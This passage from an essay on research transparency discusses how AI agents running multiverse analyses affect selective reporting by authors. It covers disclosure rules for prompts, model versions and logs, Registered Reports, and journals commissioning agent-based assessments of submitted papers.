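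Stricter referees could make this worse. Suppose a true effect has a 90% chance of passing any one reasonable check, and a referee asks for ten. If the checks were independent, all ten would pass only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The real figure would be higher because the checks share data, but many authors with true findings would still have at least one failure to report. If one failure is enough for rejection, an author does better by running 15 checks and reporting ten that pass, which an agent can do in an afternoon. Gao and Xiao, who share this concern, recommend openness and realistic expectations.

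They also suggest that authors run a multiverse before submitting a paper. If an alternative changes the conclusion, the authors could explain why it doesn't suit their setting, or accept that the conclusion depends on that choice. This would be useful if authors published what they found. But if reporting is voluntary, authors with favourable results will be keener to include them, and the others will have learned privately where their own paper is weak.

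Journals could change authors' incentives by using Registered Reports, an existing format in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to accept it before the results are known. An author with an accepted plan has much less reason to hide a failed check.

### Disclosure rules

For ordinary papers, Gao and Xiao propose that authors list the important alternatives they considered but did not use and briefly say why, without having to estimate each one. Bertran and colleagues go further for AI-generated analyses and want each one to come with a multiverse or specification curve and the prompts. Miao and colleagues would also include the model, the personas and the software that ran the agents.

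To catch the kinds of manipulation described above, a published multiverse would need to come with:

- every option that any model or person proposed, with its rating and the reason
- the choices that the grid held fixed, and the option used for each
- the test and its settings, the main summary and its cutoff, and the date on which somebody fixed them
- the estimate, standard error and p-value from every specification
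- the prompts, model versions and logs, including those of discarded runs
- every decision that a person made during the run

The last item matters because people intervene often. Gao and Xiao left notes in the logs of 99 of the 324 finance runs, mostly about routine events such as restarts. In a few cases they made a decision that could affect the result, such as which estimate in the paper was the main one.

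Full disclosure can be unfair to the people whose work is being assessed. Gao and Xiao published their pipeline but kept the grids and reports for the ten management papers private so that nobody could identify the authors. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the validator's rejections for those papers were reasonable.

For papers under review, Gao and Xiao propose that editors commission the assessment. The agents would first confirm that the main estimate can be reproduced, then give the referees a short list of the choices that change the conclusion. They would not recommend acceptance or rejection. Authors would no longer choose which run to report, but journals would need their consent and a secure system, because journals can't simply send unpublished manuscripts and data to a commercial AI company.

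Current journal rules deal mostly with data and code. Gao and Xiao note that the journals of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and management science, have moved unevenly towards requiring authors to share both. *MIS Quarterly*, a leading information systems journal, has a transparency policy that allows for different kinds of research. Sharing data and code lets a critic run the options an author tried and dropped, but it doesn't reveal which options those were.
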